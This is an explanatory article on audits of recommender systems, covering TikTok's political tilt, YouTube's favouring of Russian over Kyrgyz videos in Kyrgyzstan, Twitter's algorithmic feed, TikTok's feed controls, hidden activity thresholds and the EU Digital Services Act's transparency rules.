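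Political accounts were mostly shown videos from their own side, with no drift towards either side over time. Four more accounts watched both sides equally in January 2026, and their feeds favoured left-leaning videos. On a scale from −1 (all left-leaning) to 1 (all right-leaning), the average moved from about −0.7 to −0.8 in nine days. If the scale is the right-leaning share minus the left-leaning share, left-leaning videos rose from about 85% to 90%. Audits during the 2024 US election had found that TikTok favoured right-leaning content. Pecher and colleagues suggest that current events may explain their result. Four accounts over nine days are too little evidence of a lasting tendency.

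### Russian and Kyrgyz videos in Kyrgyzstan

Researchers have done most audits in the United States or Western Europe. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) started from a worry among parents in Kyrgyzstan that YouTube teaches their children to prefer Russian to Kyrgyz. Students in the capital, Bishkek, labelled the languages in 10,741 videos by hand.

The first test recorded the YouTube homepage shown to new accounts, 232 times each in Bishkek and the village of Kochkor. Kyrgyz and Russian videos were equally common in Bishkek, where 23% of people are native Russian speakers. Only 0.06% of people in the region around Kochkor are native Russian speakers, but new accounts in the village saw slightly more Russian videos than Kyrgyz ones, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. YouTube evidently did not adjust its recommendations to the local language.

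The second test used popular search terms. The researchers report differences as odds ratios, which divide one set of odds by another. The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For terms spelled the same in both languages, such as "TikTok" and "Harry Potter", the odds of a Russian result were 4.81 times those of a Kyrgyz one. For example, if 20% of results were in Kyrgyz, about 55% would be in Russian. Searches for topics that interest children also returned more Russian and much less Kyrgyz than searches for adult interests, even when the researchers used equal numbers of Russian and Kyrgyz terms.

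In the third test, accounts watched ten videos of one kind and then browsed at random for eight steps. Accounts that had watched Russian children's videos kept getting mostly Russian ones, and accounts that had watched Kyrgyz videos for adults kept getting mostly Kyrgyz ones. Accounts that had watched Kyrgyz children's videos began with mostly Kyrgyz recommendations, but by the last step, English videos and wordless videos each outnumbered Kyrgyz ones. These accounts also saw fewer Kyrgyz videos than brand-new accounts did.

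The evidence that YouTube favours Russian is therefore stronger for search than for browsing, where the study reports no significant lead for Russian over Kyrgyz among these accounts. Random browsing may have contributed to the loss of Kyrgyz recommendations, because each English video an account opened gave YouTube another sign of interest in English. But the accounts for Kyrgyz-speaking adults browsed the same way and kept their Kyrgyz recommendations.

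Escher and colleagues argue that a shortage of videos can't explain the results. Two channels alone offer more than 1,300 hours of children's programmes in Kyrgyz, and if supply determined the results, English would dominate, since it is the most common language on YouTube. But the Kyrgyz videos may have too few viewers for a recommender to learn who likes them. Popularity bias could therefore produce the same pattern, and the researchers list popularity measures among the possible causes.

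They also found a practical remedy. When a Kyrgyz-speaking adult had used the same device first, the child's recommendations stayed mostly Kyrgyz.

### Two versions of the same person's Twitter feed

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin et al., 2025) uses real people's Twitter (now X) feeds, which another research team recorded in February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. For each of 806 Americans, that team recorded the algorithmic feed and a feed showing posts newest first, both at the same moment. Since the person and the moment are the same, differences between the two feeds come from how Twitter selected and ranked posts for that person.

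Most participants leaned left, so the researchers matched all 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. The chronological feeds of these 376 people contained posts from about 22,900 accounts, while their algorithmic feeds contained posts from only 11,800. Musk's account appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 algorithmic ones. The accounts that lost the most reach included *The Onion*, the Associated Press and *The New York Times*.

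Right-leaning accounts gained reach in the algorithmic feed and left-leaning ones lost it, whatever the participant's own politics. The researchers then used a regression to see which characteristics went with a gain:

- Accounts that Musk had replied to or reposted reached 1.5 more of the 376 participants on average, other things being equal.
- Accounts that posted more agitating content also gained.
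- Accounts that posted more political content lost reach, as did officially verified businesses and government bodies.

With these factors included, leaning right no longer made a difference, while leaning left was still associated with a loss. Efstratiou and colleagues conclude that right-leaning accounts probably gained because of how they behaved and whom Musk noticed, not because of their politics. That is possible, but Musk may also have replied to certain accounts because the algorithm was already showing them to him. The researchers call their work descriptive, not causal.

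This study also has an activity filter. The regression covers 2,667 accounts that at least three of the matched participants followed, out of tens of thousands in the data, so it doesn't measure how the algorithm treated accounts with very small audiences.

### Do TikTok's controls change the feed?

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested whether users of TikTok's mobile app can correct a feed that has become too narrow. Their main method was to clone an account by recording the signals it sent to TikTok during viewing and sending the same signals from new accounts. In a check with cooking videos, the feeds of four clones were statistically indistinguishable from the original's, so apart from chance, later differences between clones should come from what the researchers made them do.

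First, accounts showed an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. Of the next 200 videos, 89 were about cooking, 76 about fitness and 89 about betting, compared with 17, 3 and 3 for accounts that skipped everything. The researchers then cloned the interested accounts and had the clones reject the topic in different ways. These are the shares of cooking videos in a preliminary test:

| Behaviour | Cooking videos in the feed |
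|---|---|
| Keep watching them | 30.5% |
| Skip them | 16% |
| Mark them "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The last figure was not significantly different from that of an account that had never shown an interest. In the main experiment, with five runs per topic, "Not Interested" worked significantly better than skipping in 10 of 15 runs. TikTok puts the option in the share menu or behind a long press, so many users may never find it.

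The researchers then had some clones start watching the topic again after rejecting it for 200 videos. They counted a "relapse" if a clone that resumed watching got significantly more videos on the topic than one that kept rejecting it. This happened in 11 of 15 runs when the clones had rejected the topic by skipping videos, and in five of 15 when they had used "Not Interested". The test counts only large differences. If the rejecting clone saw 20 cooking videos out of 200, the other had to see about 39 to count as a relapse.

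These accounts had gone back to watching the videos, so a relapse doesn't necessarily mean that TikTok disregarded an instruction. To test whether the old interest still affected recommendations, the researchers would also have needed new accounts that started watching the topic at the same time. If the topic filled the old accounts' feeds faster, the earlier interest must still have had an effect.

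People may reasonably expect a topic they have rejected to stay out of their feed even if they watch one related video. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, argues that an explicit pause or removal should last for a stated time, whatever the user watches in the meantime. In October 2026, Facebook began letting users describe their interests in their own words, but it combines these descriptions with its existing signals. TikTok says that its topic controls don't remove a subject completely.

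### Why audits rarely find the cause

Each of these audits observes the end of a long process. The lack of Kyrgyz children's videos could arise in at least three ways:

- **A threshold.** Videos with few views never become candidates.
- **The model.** The videos are candidates, but the ranking model gives higher scores to content with a larger audience.
- **The feedback loop.** Earlier viewers clicked on the Russian results they were offered, and the model learned from those clicks.

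Model bias, a rating threshold and a feedback loop could each produce the same feed. They may also work together, since a small bias in the model can keep a video below the threshold, and the loop can then keep it there. Moderation rules and differences in the supply of videos could also explain the feed.

A threshold is particularly hard to detect from outside, because its effect is that something does not appear. Suppose a video never turns up in n independent recommendations. The highest probability p of being shown that is still reasonably consistent with this satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives approximately

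p = 3/n

For 80,000 recommendations, p is about one in 27,000. But in a large catalogue, a niche video's fair share might be one recommendation in a million. Such a video would be missing from a sample of 80,000 about 92% of the time even if no rule excluded it.

Auditors could do better by following individual items over time. If they tracked thousands of new videos and many suddenly began to appear in recommendations at the same number of views, this would suggest a threshold. A gradual rise would fit a ranking model or a feedback loop better. Auditors would still need to rule out other causes of a sudden jump, such as a link from a popular website. FunnelAudit could trace missing items to particular retrieval methods only because its researchers had built the system themselves and could switch off its parts.

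### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act, an EU law, gives outsiders some information that audits can't provide. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Four of its requirements bear on recommender systems:

- **Risk assessment.** The largest services must assess the systemic risks they create, such as risks to fundamental rights, elections and minors, and take measures against them. The assessment has to consider the design of their recommender systems, and independent auditors check whether the company complies.
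- **Explanation.** Article 27 requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them.
- **A feed without profiling.** Article 38 requires the largest services to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user.
- **Researcher access.** Under Article 40, approved researchers can request internal data from the largest services to study systemic risks in the EU. Researchers who meet certain conditions can also get access to data that is already public.

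Pecher and colleagues read the rule on public data as permission to use automated accounts, which TikTok's terms forbid. That reading is open to question because the rule is about access to data, not fake accounts, and it covers risks in the EU, while they presented their accounts as American.

None of these provisions specifically requires a company to publish its activity thresholds. Under Article 27, a company must explain the most significant criteria for its recommendations, but it could argue that a minimum number of views is a technical detail. It might mention the minimum in a risk assessment, but it can remove confidential information from the published version.

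Researchers can compare the personalised feed with the one without profiling to see what personalisation adds. But if both feeds draw on the same candidates, an item that a threshold has removed will be missing from both, and the comparison will not reveal its removal. The feed without profiling may also be less varied across the whole audience, because a platform can meet the requirement with a list of the most popular items.

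Access to internal data is the most promising way to find thresholds. Researchers could ask how many items enter and leave each stage of the system, grouped by their number of earlier interactions. A sharp drop at one value would directly reveal a threshold. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets. Researchers also have to show a connection to a systemic risk, which would probably be easier for a study of whether small news outlets ever become candidates than for one about niche films.
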